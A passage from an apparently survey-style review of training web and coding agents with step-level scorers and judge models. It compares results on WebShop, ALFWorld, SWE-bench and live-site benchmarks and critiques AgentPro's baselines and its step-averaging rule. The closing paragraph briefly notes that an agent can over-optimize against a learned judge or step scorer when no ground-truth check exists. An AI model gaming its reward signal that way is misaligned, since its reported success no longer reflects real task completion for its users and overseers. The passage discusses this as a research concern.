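On WebShop, using a scorer to choose each action beat choosing among five complete attempts, even though the second method used the true reward. Bad early actions can spoil all five attempts, while a scorer can reject a bad action before it runs. But the scorer had five candidates per turn and the two trained agents had one, so comparing those rows doesn't isolate the value of step labels.

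Zhai and colleagues also trained a second scorer on preferences between complete runs from the same searches, so extra environment interaction can't explain the gap between it and the scorer trained on step preferences. On WebShop, with five candidates per turn, the run-trained scorer reached 0.50 and the step-trained scorer reached 0.61. With seven candidates, the scores were 0.51 and 0.63. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test set has only 100 instructions. The step-trained scorer also raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.49 to 0.64, so here too, rollouts by a weaker agent were useful for a stronger one.

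*AgentPro*, by Deng, Fan and colleagues (2025), lacks such a control. Its labeling method, which they call a tree search, runs up to three ordinary rollouts after each step and stops at the first success. The scorer learns these hard labels with cross-entropy. The agent, Llama-3.1-8B, then writes four complete solutions to each training task. The scorer marks each step as good or bad, and a solution's score is the average of the scorer's confidence in these marks, with the confidence counted as negative for bad steps. The agent imitates the highest-scoring solution, and the cycle runs five times.

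AgentPro's trained agent succeeded on 52.7% of WebShop tasks and 40.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 40.7% and 34.1% for the best competing methods. It led by 6.3 points on HotpotQA and 3.6 points on FEVER, a fact-checking task. But all the competitors used prompting without training, so these results are little evidence of the value of AgentPro's labels. The obvious comparison is an agent trained, without step labels, to imitate solutions that pass the outcome check. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, such imitation alone raised a smaller model's WebShop reward from 0.30 to 0.44.

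Averaging over steps is also a questionable way to choose solutions. If an agent makes a fatal mistake only at the last step of a 20-step run, and the scorer judges every step correctly with full confidence, the run scores (19 − 1)/20 = 0.9. A successful run scores only 0.85 if the scorer is 85% confident that each step is good, so the agent would be trained to imitate the failed run.

### Larger models and real websites

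The best evidence on a larger model comes from the 14-billion-parameter coding agent described earlier, which was trained by comparing actions from restored states and beat GRPO by 5 points at equal training time. Li and colleagues report that GRPO reached 36.4% on SWE-bench Verified after 188 GPU-hours, and that extending it to the 321 GPU-hours used by branching added only 0.3 points. On WebShop, He and colleagues found the same pattern for Branching Policy Optimization at an equal number of runs.

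On real websites, recent training methods get their step rewards from other sources. *PRO-CUA* uses a judge model to score actions that never run. Its agent with 8 billion parameters beat the version trained with rule-based rewards by 9.4 points on WebVoyager and 5.6 on Mind2Web-Live, gains similar to the smaller agent's. *OpAgent* (2026) describes training on both live sites and WebArena. Fixed rules score whether each action worked, and a judge model scores the whole run from screenshots.

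*OpenWebRL* has a judge give each run a single reward, based on the history and recent screenshots, and uses no step rewards. To save money, it trains an 8-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 runs that GPT-4.1 had already judged. An agent can over-optimize against a learned judge just as it can against a step scorer, and on a live site there is often no database to check whether the task really succeeded.
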